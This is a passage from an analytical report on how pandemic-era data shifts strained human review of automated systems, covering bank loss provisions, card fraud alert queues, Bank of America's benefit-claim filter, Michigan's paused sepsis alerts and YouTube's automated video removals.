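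By contrast, Ormazabal, López-Espinosa and Sakasai, in *Switching from Incurred to Expected Loan Loss Provisioning*, studied systemically important banks from 74 countries and found that provisions under expected-loss rules predicted banks' future risk better than provisions under the old incurred-loss rules. So the forward-looking estimates contain information about risk, but the study covers total provisions and can't show whether the overlays contributed any of it.

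Banks' behavior in 2020 also doesn't look much like simple profit smoothing. Overlays increased provisions in a terrible year, when a bank trying to support its profits would have cut them. A more cynical reading is that banks used the year to build a reserve for later, because investors already expected bad news and would react less to higher provisions.

The first half of 2021 is harder to interpret. The models had produced very large charges in 2020 and then swung towards releases, and most of the banks that gave figures countered the swing by adding to their overlays. A bank might do this because it believed state support had only delayed defaults, or because it wanted less volatile profits, and its accounts would look the same either way. A written record of why the bank added to its overlay and what would lead it to release the money would help to distinguish the two motives, but only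 if the bank wrote it before knowing how profits would turn out.

### Were the overlays right?

The obvious way to test an overlay is forecast value added, the measure used for planners' adjustments, with later loan losses in place of sales. Nobody appears to have published such a test for overlays. In the hotel example, where staff raised the estimate from £80,000 to £120,000, the overlay would have made the estimate more accurate if the bank later lost more than £100,000.

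Many banks may be unable to run this test on themselves. The EBA found in 2023 that banks differed widely in how they checked their estimates against outcomes. Some left overlays out of these checks, and some did not act properly on poor results.

Amaral's master's dissertation on 36 EU banks in 2020 and 2021 comes closest. Larger overlays were associated with lower share prices, but they did not significantly help to predict a bank's earnings or operating cash flow. This is weak evidence against the overlays because the sample is small and covers only two years. Earnings are also a poor stand-in for loan losses, since an overlay lowers earnings in the year a bank adds it and raises them when the bank releases it.

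The fall in coverage suggests that banks set aside too much in 2020. Average coverage rose from 1.57% of loans in 2019 to 1.83% in 2020, then fell to 1.53% by the end of 2021 and kept falling. Overlays had mostly added to provisions that the models had already increased, so they probably moved the total further from actual losses. But coverage also falls when banks write off or sell bad loans, so the decline is an imprecise measure of the error. Setting the money aside may still have been reasonable, because in December 2020 no bank could know how long governments would keep supporting its borrowers, and an expected loss has to allow for support ending early.

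## Payment fraud detection: the limits of manual review

Fraud staff have to judge payments one at a time, often while the customer waits, unlike the bank staff who adjust loan-loss provisions. Banks and large online shops were well prepared for 2020 in one respect, because they already had staff who reviewed suspicious payments every day and had the authority to approve or block them. But they had sized those teams for the number of alerts in a normal year.

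### From score to decision

A fraud model compares each payment with the card's past use and with the patterns of known frauds. *Comparative Evaluation of Anomaly Detection Methods for Fraud Detection* (Thimonier, Popineau and colleagues, 2023) used 145 inputs for online payments at a major French bank. These inputs included plain facts, such as the amount and currency, and computed values, such as running averages. According to *Cybercriminals adapt to coronavirus faster than the A.I. cops hunting them* (Kahn, 2020), automated systems can also check the delivery address, the registered address and the customer's device.

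The model turns these inputs into a score. Suppose the score is the probability p that the payment is fraudulent. Suppose also that a missed fraud costs the bank £200, declining an honest customer costs it £20, and a review costs £1.50 and always gives the right answer. The expected cost of each choice is then

approve: p × £200
decline: (1 − p) × £20
review: £1.50

Manual review is the cheapest option when the probability of fraud is between 0.75% and 92.5%. The software should therefore approve payments that score below that range, decline those that score above it and send the rest to a person.

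When reviewers are scarce, time spent on one alert leaves less for others, so the bank should treat each review as more expensive. At £10 a review, the range for human review shrinks to between 5% and 50%, and the software handles many more cases alone.

### Why honest customers looked like thieves

Route Fifty's *Securing pandemic relief programs from fraud* (2021) gives the example of a teacher buying 25 laptops with a school purchasing card, which would almost certainly have been fraud in 2019 but made sense in 2020.

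New delivery addresses caused similar trouble. Ajay Bhalla, who runs Mastercard's cyber and intelligence business, described to Kahn a manager working from home who makes a one-off purchase on a personal laptop. The company card is registered to the office address, and the goods are going to a colleague's house. The system may flag the purchase even though it is legitimate.

First-time online buyers had too little history for a model to classify their payments reliably. In a survey cited by the technical publisher O'Reilly, 47% of respondents had opened a new online shopping account in 2020. Running averages mean little for a card with few payments, so Thimonier and colleagues excluded cards with fewer than 50, but a bank can't exclude its new customers.

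Some of this was concept drift, since the same purchase no longer carried the same risk. Suppose a bank normally sees 150 large orders to new addresses a day, of which 50 are fraudulent. Its model learns to give each one a 33% risk of fraud. In lockdown, honest orders rise from 100 to 2,000 a day, while fraudulent ones stay at 50. The true risk falls to 2.4%, but the model still scores each order at 33% and sends 1,900 more honest orders a day to review. A £1.50 review is still worthwhile at the lower risk, but not if reviewers are so scarce that each review effectively costs £10.

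Criminals also changed what they bought. Pedro Bizarro, co-founder of the fraud-detection company Feedzai, told Kahn that thieves who could no longer buy things like expensive airline tickets were using stolen cards for groceries, which he called "sugar and rice" fraud. These purchases look ordinary, so making the model less suspicious of bulk orders would not help catch them.

### The staffing arithmetic

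Suppose a hypothetical bank handles a million payments a day, of which 1,000 are fraudulent. Its model flags 800 of the fraudulent payments and 0.5% of the legitimate ones (4,995), and all 5,795 go to reviewers. If each reviewer can check 100 payments a day, the bank needs 58 reviewers.

If the model starts flagging 1% of honest payments, there are 800 + 9,990 = 10,790 alerts, and the bank needs 108 reviewers. The model catches the same frauds and still passes 99% of honest payments, but the team has to grow by 86% because honest payments vastly outnumber frauds. The imbalance is even greater in reality, as only about 0.026% of payments on European cards were fraudulent in 2020, according to the ECB's *Card fraud in Europe declined notably in 2021*.

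The work also becomes less rewarding, because a reviewer who used to find 14 frauds in every 100 alerts now finds seven. People who see mostly false alarms may stop looking carefully, which is also a problem in hospitals.

If the team stays at 58, about 4,990 alerts a day go unreviewed. After a week, clearing the backlog would take the whole team six days, and customers won't wait that long to buy groceries. The bank therefore has to let software decide some cases. The table compares its options, assuming that reviewers are always right and, for the last row, that a higher threshold reduces the frauds caught from 800 to 600.

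| Response when the model flags 1% of honest payments | Reviewers | Frauds missed per day | Honest payments declined per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review every alert | 108 | 200 | 0 |
| Review 5,800 at random, approve the rest | 58 | 570 | 0 |
| Review 5,800 at random, decline the rest | 58 | 200 | 4,620 |
| Raise the threshold until it flags only 0.5% of honest payments | 56 | 400 | 0 |

Raising the threshold misses fewer frauds than approving a random set of the alerts that reviewers can't get to, because it drops the least suspicious alerts first. Hiring would be better still, since 50 more reviewers at £150 a day cost £7,500, while the 200 extra frauds missed at the higher threshold cost £40,000 at £200 each. (The average UK loss per case of card fraud in 2020 was £203, according to *Fraud* (2021), a report by the banking trade body UK Finance.) But a bank can change a threshold in an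 afternoon, and it would have struggled to recruit and train 50 people in the first weeks of a lockdown.

Going back to an older rule-based system could have made the queue longer. Bholat and colleagues mention a large UK bank that used machine learning to cut false positives in its money-laundering checks by 70%. If the gain were the same for card fraud, returning to the old rules would multiply the invented bank's normal 4,995 false alerts by 3.3, and the bank would need about 175 reviewers. On these figures, a damaged model that flags twice as many legitimate payments as before still creates less work than the old rules.

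### What the payment industry reported

*How Consumers' Weird Pandemic Buying Behavior Is Messing Up AI Models* (Heaven, 2020), an MIT Technology Review article, describes people correcting a fraud model. David Excell, founder of the fraud-detection company Featurespace, said its AI had not been hit too badly. People were still using Amazon and Netflix but had stopped buying expensive items or spending in new places, the kinds of purchases that usually raise suspicion. He called the new pattern "a contraction of their old habits".

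Featurespace's engineers intervened only to adjust for a surge in purchases of garden equipment and power tools. In the bulk-order example, one such adjustment could remove 1,900 alerts a day, enough to occupy 19 reviewers.

Bhalla at Mastercard was similarly calm. He said people had moved online, but what they bought, which brands they chose and how much they spent had not changed too dramatically. Systems that check several forms of identification could therefore "easily cope", except in cases like the manager working from home.

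Others described more serious trouble. WatersTechnology's *AI Fraud Systems Frazzled by Covid-19* reported that changes in customer behavior were causing banks' machine learning systems to produce false positives. Chartis Research's *Fraud-busting in the new ‘normal’* described financial firms with more alerts and more false positives but fewer staff, so they carried out fewer investigations, and more slowly.

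These accounts can all be true, because a grocery payment and a company's laptop order pose very different problems. But Featurespace and Mastercard both had an interest in sounding reassuring, and neither gave an error rate. The Bank of England's survey doesn't settle the matter, since it didn't cover fraud models separately.

Some evidence suggests that firms relaxed their checks when they ran short of reviewers. *Future of fraud* (2021), from Cybersource, a payments company owned by Visa, says that some merchants struggled to keep their fraud teams at peak-season size for so long, and that merchants may have accepted orders they would once have rejected. FICO's *Top 5 Fraud Manager Considerations During COVID-19* advised firms with fewer people in the office to let software resolve more cases. Michal Pechoucek, then chief technology officer of the security company Avast, warned in Kahn's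 article that firms with too many false positives would raise their thresholds or turn their systems off, though he named no firm that had turned its system off. He also thought that hackers might trigger false alarms on purpose so that analysts would relax before the real attack.

Feedzai chose to retrain its models. Bizarro said the company had once needed at least 12 months of data to train a good model but could now manage with a few months. At a large national bank, he said, even five days would provide tens of millions of payments. However, training also requires knowing which of those payments were fraudulent, and some cardholders don't notice a theft until they read their statement. A bank that automatically declines a payment may never find out whether it was legitimate. Reviewers determine whether some payments are fraudulent, so an overloaded review team can also slow retraining.

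### Fraud losses and the missing error rates

No card network, bank or payment company appears to have published its false-positive rate from before and after March 2020. The official statistics show only how much fraud got through and how much the banks stopped.

By that measure, British banks held up well. UK Finance's *2020 Half Year Fraud Update* (2020) compares the first half of 2020 with the same months of 2019. Card fraud losses fell by 8% to £288.2 million, but card spending also fell by 8%, so losses stayed at 8.4p per £100 spent. Banks stopped £487.2 million of attempted card fraud, about the same amount as a year earlier, and their share of the total attempted rose from about 61% to 63%.

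The ECB's figures are similar. The value of fraud on European cards fell by 7.7% in 2020, while the value of card payments fell by 6.9%.

Within these totals, the mix of fraud types changed. Over the whole of 2020, UK cases involving lost or stolen cards fell by 30%, while cases of remote purchase fraud, in which criminals use stolen card details online or by phone, rose by 12%. Losses from remote purchase fraud fell by 4%, and UK Finance infers that banks were stopping each case sooner. That may be right, but smaller thefts, such as Bizarro's groceries, would produce the same pattern.

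More importantly, a bank could have kept its fraud losses down by declining far more honest customers. In the table above, the bank that reviews every alert and the bank that declines the alerted payments it can't review both miss 200 frauds a day. Their loss figures would be identical, although the second bank turns away 4,620 honest customers a day.

Thimonier and colleagues provide a rare comparison of a fraud model's performance before and after the pandemic began, though in a research test and not a live system. They trained a LightGBM model on pre-pandemic payments in two countries, then tested it on other payments from the same period and on payments from 2020 onward. They set it to flag exactly as many payments as there were frauds. In the first country, about 22% of flagged payments were fraudulent in the older data and only 0.7% in the newer data. In the second, the share fell from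 17% to 0.5%.

If a live model had deteriorated this much, its reviewers would have found almost no fraud. But the researchers deliberately did not retrain the model, and criminals would have changed their methods in that time even without a pandemic. The older and newer payments also came from separate datasets, so differences in how the bank compiled them may explain part of the fall. The result is better evidence for the value of retraining than for how badly banks' models performed in April 2020.

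The researchers also tested anomaly detection methods, which learn only what honest payments look like and flag whatever differs. These methods should hold up when only criminals change their behavior, but in 2020 honest customers changed theirs too. Some were steadier than LightGBM, but even on the older data fewer than 2% of the payments they flagged were fraudulent, so they would have been a poor fallback.

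### Bank of America's fraud filter

The best-documented failure of manual review in the pandemic happened at Bank of America and didn't involve a machine learning model. The bank issued prepaid cards on which 12 American states paid unemployment benefits. If money disappeared from a card, the holder could file a claim, which the bank had to investigate. According to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Consent Order* (2022), until September 2020 investigators could compare the transaction's location with the holder's home, watch footage from a cash machine or contact the holder.

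Claims surged that summer. On September 28 the bank switched to an automatic filter with three indicators of fraud by the claimant. If a claim met any of them, the bank rejected it without further investigation and usually froze the account, including the benefits in it. In an internal presentation that month, the bank acknowledged that identifying fraud would take a detailed review of specific accounts, which "given the volume, is unmanageable."

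By the CFPB's count, the bank wrongly rejected about 188,000 claims in this way before it stopped in June 2021. Some people went months without their benefits, and some faced eviction or lost their cars. The bank also applied the filter to old claims and took back the money for more than 11,000 that its staff had already investigated and paid.

The volume may have been manageable. Wrongly rejected claims averaged roughly 1,000 per working day, so if an investigator could finish ten a day, the bank would have needed about 100 investigators to review them. The full workload was larger, because criminals were also filing false claims, and the bank would have had to train the new investigators. Still, it had $2.5 trillion in assets and several months' warning. Through September, fewer than 300 contractors were taking these claims by phone for the whole country, and in May and June callers waited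 nearly two hours on average.

Correcting a wrong decision also required people. Until March 2021, the bank generally told Californians with frozen accounts to verify their identity through the state's unemployment agency. In July 2020 that agency had about 1,400 staff for 6.7 million calls a week, and in August it was resolving only 1% of calls. The bank had not told the agency about the filter before introducing it.

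Federal regulators fined the bank $225 million, according to the CFPB's *Federal regulators fine Bank of America $225 million*. The order, which the bank accepted without admitting or denying the findings, bars it from rejecting these claims or freezing these accounts based only on an automated filter.

Similarly, U.S. Bank widened its criteria for freezing benefit cards in the summer of 2020 and froze tens of thousands of accounts, according to JD Supra's *CFPB Orders National Bank to Pay Nearly $21 Million*. The CFPB's *Consent Order* (2023) found that the bank gave affected customers no adequate way to prove their identity and quickly regain access to their benefits. U.S. Bank also neither admitted nor denied the findings. At both banks, a simple rule could freeze an account instantly, but there were too few staff to handle the manual work of unfreezing accounts.

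## A hospital that switched off its sepsis alerts

In April 2020 the University of Michigan's hospital switched off its automated sepsis warnings because its nurses could not keep up with them. This is the best-documented pause of a machine learning model in the pandemic, with a published date, a reason and a known decision-maker. Bank of America, by contrast, automated its fraud investigations when its staff could not keep up with the claims.

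### From vital signs to an alert

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to an infection in which the patient's organs begin to fail. At least 1.7 million people in the United States develop it each year and nearly 270,000 die, according to official figures in Fierce Healthcare's *Epic’s sepsis algorithm may have caused alert fatigue*. Prompt antibiotics and fluids save lives, but the early signs, such as fever, a fast heartbeat and confusion, have many other causes.

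The Epic Sepsis Model is meant to warn staff of sepsis early. Its maker, Epic Systems, sells the electronic health records that more than half of American hospitals and health systems use. Every 15 minutes, the software calculates a score from 0 to 100 from the vital signs, laboratory results and other data in a patient's record. In Piatek's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*, Karandeep Singh, a physician and researcher at Michigan, explains that the score is the percentage chance of developing sepsis in the next six hours. The software alerts staff if the score reaches a threshold. Epic suggested one between 5 and 8, and Michigan chose 6.

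The original model is a logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results to get a total z, and turns the total into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Suppose a patient's inputs add up to −3.2, which gives a probability of about 4% and no alert. The patient then develops a fever, which adds 0.7 in this invented example. The total rises to −2.5 and the probability to about 8%, so the software sends an alert. It adds the same 0.7 whether the fever comes from a bacterial infection or COVID-19. Epic built the model on more than 400,000 patient encounters from 2013 to 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model*, so none of the fevers in that data came from COVID-19.

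### Who noticed and who decided

Michigan paused the alerts between three and four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient (Wong, Cao and colleagues, *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, 2021). Nurses had reported too many alerts, and Singh said the levels "felt untenable". Staff who get many false alarms can start to ignore the real ones, a problem known as alert fatigue. Anand Habib, a San Francisco physician, told MedCity News about a patient whose lung disease caused breathlessness and a rapid heartbeat (*Popular sepsis prediction model works ‘substantially worse’ than claimed, researchers find*, 2021). Two or three times a day, the software prompted staff to consider whether the patient was septic. Each time, he said, the nurses wondered whether they were failing the patient.

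The hospital's governing committee for clinical AI was responsible for the decision, according to *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, a 2021 letter to the New England Journal of Medicine by Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues. Singh, a co-author, headed what appears to be the same committee. The nurses could therefore complain to people who had the power to act within weeks.

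The hospital seems to have stopped only the alerts. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) uses scores for Michigan's patients up to December 2020, so the software apparently kept calculating them in the background. Pausing a model this way is useful because researchers can later check what it would have flagged.

None of these accounts mentions a replacement tool. Doctors and nurses presumably watched patients, ordered blood tests and started antibiotics if they suspected sepsis, as they always had. Hospitals also had an older kind of automatic alert, based on simple rules about signs such as temperature, heart rate and breathing. It would probably have been a poor fallback, since many COVID-19 patients were feverish and breathing fast.

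### More alerts from fewer patients

Wong and colleagues then checked whether the nurses' impression was right and whether other hospitals had the same problem. They collected scores from 24 hospitals in four health systems in Michigan, New York, Massachusetts and Missouri, and aligned them by the date of the first COVID-19 case.

| Weeks from first COVID-19 case | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
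|---|---|---|---|
| 3 before | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| 0 | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 1 after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 2 after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 3 after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 5 after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Between three weeks before and three weeks after the first case, daily alerts rose by 43% while the number of patients fell by 35%, so there were about 2.2 times as many alerts per patient (1.43 ÷ 0.65). The increase was fairly widespread among the larger hospitals and more mixed among the smaller ones.

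The researchers applied a threshold of 6 at every hospital and counted at most one alert per patient per day. This makes the hospitals comparable, but the counts don't exactly match the alerts staff saw. Nurses at a hospital that used a threshold of 5, or repeated its alerts, would have seen more.

### Sicker patients or misleading fevers?

Part of the rise occurred because hospitals had canceled planned operations, so many of the healthier patients were gone. But even if none of the 3,525 missing patients would have set off an alert, the usual 953 alerts would have come to 14% of the remaining 6,634 patients. The actual share was 21%, so the missing patients can't explain at least 410 alerts a day.

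One possibility is data drift, a change in the mix of patients. COVID-19 patients were sicker, and a working model should flag more patients when more of them are in serious danger. The other possibility is concept drift, a change in how strongly symptoms indicate sepsis. If a virus is causing most of the fevers, a fever is weaker evidence of bacterial sepsis than it used to be, and the model overstates the risk.

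The alert counts fit both explanations. Suppose 100 of the original 953 daily alerts were correct. If the new patients were just sicker and the model worked as well as before, about 143 of the 1,363 alerts would be correct. If all the additional alerts were false, only 100 would be correct. Telling these cases apart requires knowing which patients had sepsis, and Wong and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy. Singh co-wrote both their study and a letter four months earlier that called the alerts "spurious" and attributed them to a change in the link between fever and bacterial sepsis. The study's conclusion is more cautious, and its data don't support a stronger one.

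Even a study that measured the alerts' accuracy would have trouble showing whether they were useful. Viruses can cause sepsis too, so an alert for a COVID-19 patient with failing organs may be correct. It may still be of little use, because hospitals had designed their response to sepsis mainly for bacterial infections, and antibiotics don't treat viruses.

Kamran and colleagues cite later research on nine hospitals as showing that the model separated patients with and without sepsis about equally well whether or not they had COVID-19. This seems to count against concept drift but doesn't rule it out. If COVID-19 added four points to every infected patient's score, the order of those patients would stay the same, but many more of them would reach the threshold of 6. Raising the threshold for those patients might then have worked as well as pausing the alerts. The University of Michigan's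 *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that, in the same research, the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis and more patients with several conditions. Sicker patients alone may therefore make the model less accurate, in which case the two explanations overlap.

### What the hospital gave up

The hospital probably lost little by switching off the alerts, because the model had not been very good before the pandemic. The best evidence is *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), which covers 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of those stays.

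The model's area under the curve was 0.63, meaning that it gave a random patient with sepsis a higher score than a random patient without it 63% of the time. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, and Epic had reported 76% to 83%. With the threshold at 6, the model flagged 6,971 stays. Only 843 of these (12%) involved sepsis, and they made up 33% of all sepsis cases. Staff would have had to check about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis.

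Most of those 843 patients were already getting antibiotics in time. The other 183 had not been treated promptly. They amounted to about four patients a week, out of some 150 the model flagged each week. A pause in the alerts might have harmed only these patients, and only if staff would have acted on the alerts.

Kamran and colleagues then asked how much the model's score depends on what clinicians have already done. The model's inputs include antibiotic orders, which doctors place once they suspect an infection. The researchers studied 77,582 stays and counted only scores from before certain points.

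| Scores counted | Area under the curve | Sepsis cases caught | Alerts correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before clinicians ordered any related test or treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In 85% of sepsis cases, clinicians had ordered a test or treatment before the patient met the formal criteria. The model did no better than chance before they acted, so its predictions largely reflected what clinicians already suspected.

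A patient's record also contains less information early in a stay, which explains some of the drop. To allow for this, the researchers built a simple model that didn't use clinicians' orders. Its area under the curve fell too, from 0.60 to 0.51, but by less than the Epic model's.

There is also evidence that the alerts help. ContagionLive's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics* describes a randomized trial at MetroHealth in Cleveland, which found that they sped up antibiotics in the emergency department. Epic cites a study at the hospital group Prisma Health that linked the model to 4% lower sepsis mortality. The company also objected that the 2021 validation did not account for the tuning a hospital should do first. Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* quotes Epic's advice that a higher threshold suits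 attending physicians and nurses.

The Michigan and MetroHealth results may be compatible, because MetroHealth sent its alerts to pharmacists as well as doctors, and pharmacists reportedly valued them most. Even when the doctor already suspects sepsis, an alert can prompt the pharmacist to prepare the drug sooner.

Michigan doesn't appear to have published how quickly its sepsis patients got antibiotics before and after the pause. The 2019 figures may also understate the loss from the pause, because exhausted staff on a crowded ward could miss more cases than in a normal year. But with the alerts on, those staff would also have had to answer seven false alarms for every real one.

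### A model that advises and a model that decides

Michigan could stop its alerts quickly because the model only gave advice. Nurses and doctors had been examining patients and ordering treatment all along, whether or not an alert arrived, and they already had the skills, monitors, laboratory and authority they needed. Other models make decisions that take effect unless somebody intervenes, as when ordering software buys stock or a fraud filter freezes an account. When a firm pauses a model like that, people have to take over its decisions, and lenders and retailers ran short of people to do this.

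The pause also reduced nurses' workload. Three weeks after the first COVID-19 case, the 24 hospitals averaged 57 alerts a day each. If a nurse took ten minutes to check on a patient after each alert, each hospital would spend nine and a half hours of nursing time a day on them. A bank that stopped checking its fraud alerts would also save time, but it would let more thefts through.

The failure was also easy to notice, since too many alerts annoy the people who receive them. Missed patients can be harder to notice. New America's *Algorithms Couldn't Predict How the Pandemic Would Affect Our Lives* (2022) describes a model with this problem at the hospital where its two authors worked. The model identified very sick cancer patients so that doctors could talk to them about end-of-life care. During the pandemic it became 30% less likely to identify a patient who needed that conversation, because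 sick people were avoiding hospitals and their records contained less for the model to use. Doctors could switch that model off as easily as Michigan switched off its alerts, but they would first have to notice the patients it hadn't flagged.

### The alerts came back

Michigan later turned the alerts back on, though the date doesn't seem to be public. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) covers four health systems, including Michigan, that used the original model for live alerts until they replaced it with Epic's second version. Michigan's data on the new version begin in November 2024, so the old alerts must have returned before then.

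The second version combines many small decision trees, and each hospital tunes it on its own past patients. At Michigan its area under the curve was 0.82, or 0.80 when the researchers counted only scores from before clinicians acted. At a threshold that caught 60% of cases, 13% of alerts were correct. The old model caught just over half that share of cases in 2019, with about the same proportion of false alarms. The comparison is rough because the two studies defined sepsis differently. The newer study also excluded the 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases that met the criteria in the first hour, before a blood count was available.

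Many hospitals now limit alert fatigue by muting repeat alerts for the same patient for some hours. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) simulated this at one health system with an untuned copy of the new version. Muting lowered the area under the curve to 0.53, barely better than chance, because early false alarms caused useful later alerts to be muted.

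The alerts may be harder to switch off now than in April 2020. Ideally, Wong, Currey and colleagues would have tested both versions silently, with no alerts reaching the staff, but they write that this was not feasible because the hospitals were "dependent on these models for clinical care". They don't explain how the hospitals depend on them. Hospital procedures may require the alerts, or staff may have come to rely on them. If staff do rely on them, the concern that doctors who use AI lose skill would apply here too.

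## YouTube: more automation when the human reviewers were sent home

Michigan's hospital could stop its sepsis alerts because its nurses and doctors were still on the wards. YouTube, by contrast, sent many of its human reviewers home in March 2020 and let its models remove videos that a person would normally have checked first. In September it said it was returning more of those decisions to people.

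### The model flags, a person decides

YouTube removes videos that break its rules, such as spam, extremist propaganda and anything that endangers children. In 2017 it introduced machine learning to find such videos for people to review, and a year later machines were the first to detect 81% of the videos it removed, according to YouTube (2018). By the last quarter of 2019 the share was about 90%, or nearly 5.3 million of 5.9 million videos.

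That figure covers removed videos that software noticed first. The software normally passed these to more than 10,000 human moderators for a ruling, as Tubefilter (2020) reported, so Android Central's *YouTube removed nearly 6 million videos for violations in a three-month period* misreads the figure when it takes it to mean that people had no part in those removals. Software did remove some videos by itself even then. The OECD's *Transparency Reporting on Terrorist and Violent Extremist Content Online 2022* (2022) says reviewers handled whatever the software had not already taken down.

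YouTube employs reviewers largely to judge context. A news report and a propaganda film may contain the same footage of an attack, and YouTube's rules protect the news report if it has an educational or documentary purpose. Reviewers also overrule the software, clearing millions of flagged videos every quarter, according to *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19*, YouTube's August 2020 account of the change. Their decisions then become training data for the models.

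### Two ways to manage without reviewers

Reviewers couldn't do this work from home, for what the platforms called privacy and legal reasons, according to *The State of AI Ethics Report (June 2020)* (2020). YouTube saw two options. It could flag fewer videos, so that the remaining reviewers could still check them all, or let the software remove videos without human review.

Suppose the software flags 1,000 videos a day, of which 700 break the rules, and the remaining reviewers can check only 300. If YouTube sends them just the 300 most suspicious videos, and 280 of those break the rules, the reviewers remove the 280 and clear the other 20. No video is wrongly removed, but 420 that break the rules stay up. If the software instead removes everything it flags, all 700 videos that break the rules come down, along with 300 that don't.

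As with fraud alerts, the right cutoff depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If leaving up a harmful video is as bad as removing an innocent one, the software should remove videos that are more than 50% likely to break the rules. If leaving up the harmful video is four times as bad, the cutoff falls to 20%.

YouTube chose to remove more videos, citing the safety of its community. It hasn't said how it weighed mistaken removals against leaving harmful videos up, but its actions fit that reason. It accepted the lowest accuracy for violent extremism and child safety, where a missed video could do the most harm. Removals in those areas more than tripled, and included dares and challenges that people had posted innocently. The choice probably suited the company commercially too, since an extremist video left online can become a scandal, while a mistaken removal mostly harms the person who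 uploaded the video.

### Removals, appeals and restored videos

Tubefilter's *YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In A Single Quarter* gives YouTube's totals for the first half of 2020. The table adds the previous quarter from Engadget's *YouTube’s appeal process is largely ineffective* (2020) and a later quarter from ThePrint's *YouTube removed 5.6 million videos during July-September for violating community guidelines* (2022). The last two columns are calculated from the others.

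| Quarter | Videos removed | Appeals | Videos restored | Restored, share of appeals | Restored, share of removals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oct–Dec 2019 | 5.9 million | 109,000 | 23,000 | 22% | 0.4% |
| Jan–Mar 2020 | 6.1 million | 166,000 | 41,000 | 25% | 0.7% |
| Apr–Jun 2020 | 11.4 million | 325,000 | 161,000 | 50% | 1.4% |
| Jul–Sep 2022 | 5.6 million | 271,000 | 29,000 | 11% | 0.5% |

Removals rose by 87% in the second quarter of 2020. YouTube said they more than doubled, but its totals don't support that. Software was the first to detect 95% of the removed videos, according to Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation* (2020). That share was up only slightly from 90% in late 2019, because the big change was in what happened after a video was flagged.

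The restoration rate doubled, and the additional removals were probably less accurate than that suggests. If the first 6.1 million removals led to the same number of appeals and successful appeals as in the previous quarter, the additional 5.3 million led to 159,000 appeals, of which 120,000 (about 75%) succeeded.

The number of mistakes among the 11.4 million removals is much harder to estimate. The 161,000 restored videos are close to a minimum, since fewer than 3% of removals led to an appeal. Applying the 50% success rate of appeals to every removal would give 5.7 million mistakes, which is surely too high, because spammers have little reason to appeal. Still, reviewers used to clear millions of flagged videos each quarter, so the true number could plausibly be in the millions.

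The rate also depends on the people judging appeals, who knew that software had made many of these decisions and may have been quicker to reverse them. The figures for 2019 are not fully comparable, because in June 2020 YouTube stopped counting complaints about other penalties, such as age restrictions, as appeals. The first quarter of 2020 includes about two weeks of the new arrangement.

Although the policy was meant to remove harmful videos quickly, only 42% of the videos removed in the second quarter of 2020 had no views, compared with 65% of those flagged by software in late 2019. The two figures cover slightly different groups, but 95% of removals started from a software flag, so that can't explain much of the gap. The drop may partly continue an older trend, since the share had been as high as 80% in spring 2019. Another possible reason is that a model that flags videos more readily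 also catches older ones that people have already watched.

### Strikes and appeals

Normally, a creator who breaks the rules gets a warning the first time and a strike after that. The first strike stops the creator from uploading for a week and the second for two weeks. A third within 90 days closes the channel. Under the policy YouTube announced in March, it would not issue a strike for a video that software removed without human review unless it had high confidence that the video broke the rules. A creator whose video was removed by mistake would therefore usually lose that video but not the channel.

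This may also explain why creators appealed about the same share of removals as before (2.9%, compared with 2.7%), even though far more of the removals were wrong. Some creators probably didn't bother to appeal because they had no strike to overturn.

People still reviewed appeals. In March YouTube warned that appeals would take longer, but by August it said it had assigned extra staff to them. This was an efficient use of scarce reviewers, who had 325,000 appeals to check in the second quarter, whereas checking every removal would have meant 11.4 million decisions. Creators' appeals determined which removals were reviewed, and creators who were sure of their case were the most likely to appeal. The drawback is that a video stays offline until its appeal is decided, which matters much more for news than for a cooking lesson. Creators who don't know how to appeal, or have given up on the process,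 also get no review.

YouTube said it might in some cases keep unreviewed videos out of search results, its homepage and its recommendations, so some creators may have lost viewers even though their videos stayed up. It hasn't said how many videos this affected, and creators could hardly have appealed.

The protections also didn't end complaints about strikes. In August 2020, according to Techdirt, YouTube gave strikes to several well-known creators, then apologized and reversed them. The creators' fame presumably helped them get the strikes reversed. It isn't clear whether software or people had issued the strikes.

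### The return to human review

In September Neal Mohan, YouTube's chief product officer, told the Financial Times that the company was bringing back more human moderators. Tubefilter (2020) quotes him as saying that machines "couldn’t be as precise as humans", so YouTube had decided at the start of the pandemic to err on the side of removing too much. Google, YouTube's parent, had already warned in March, in *Actions to reduce the need for people to come into our offices*, that automated review was not always as accurate as human review and that some innocent videos would come down.

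YouTube didn't say how many reviewers were returning or what share of decisions they would make. By the third quarter of 2022, the restoration rate had fallen to 11%, lower than before the pandemic. A return to human checks could explain the drop, but so could two years of improvements to the models or a stricter appeals team.

### What Facebook left undone

Facebook also sent its reviewers home in March. Its figures show that some of the work at Facebook and its subsidiary Instagram didn't get done, whereas YouTube's show the effects of software making decisions that people used to make. The table shows how many posts, photos and other items the company acted on, usually by removing them or covering them with a warning.

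| Items acted on in 2020 | Jan–Mar | Apr–Jun | Jul–Sep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-injury, Facebook | 1.7 million | 911,000 | 1.3 million |
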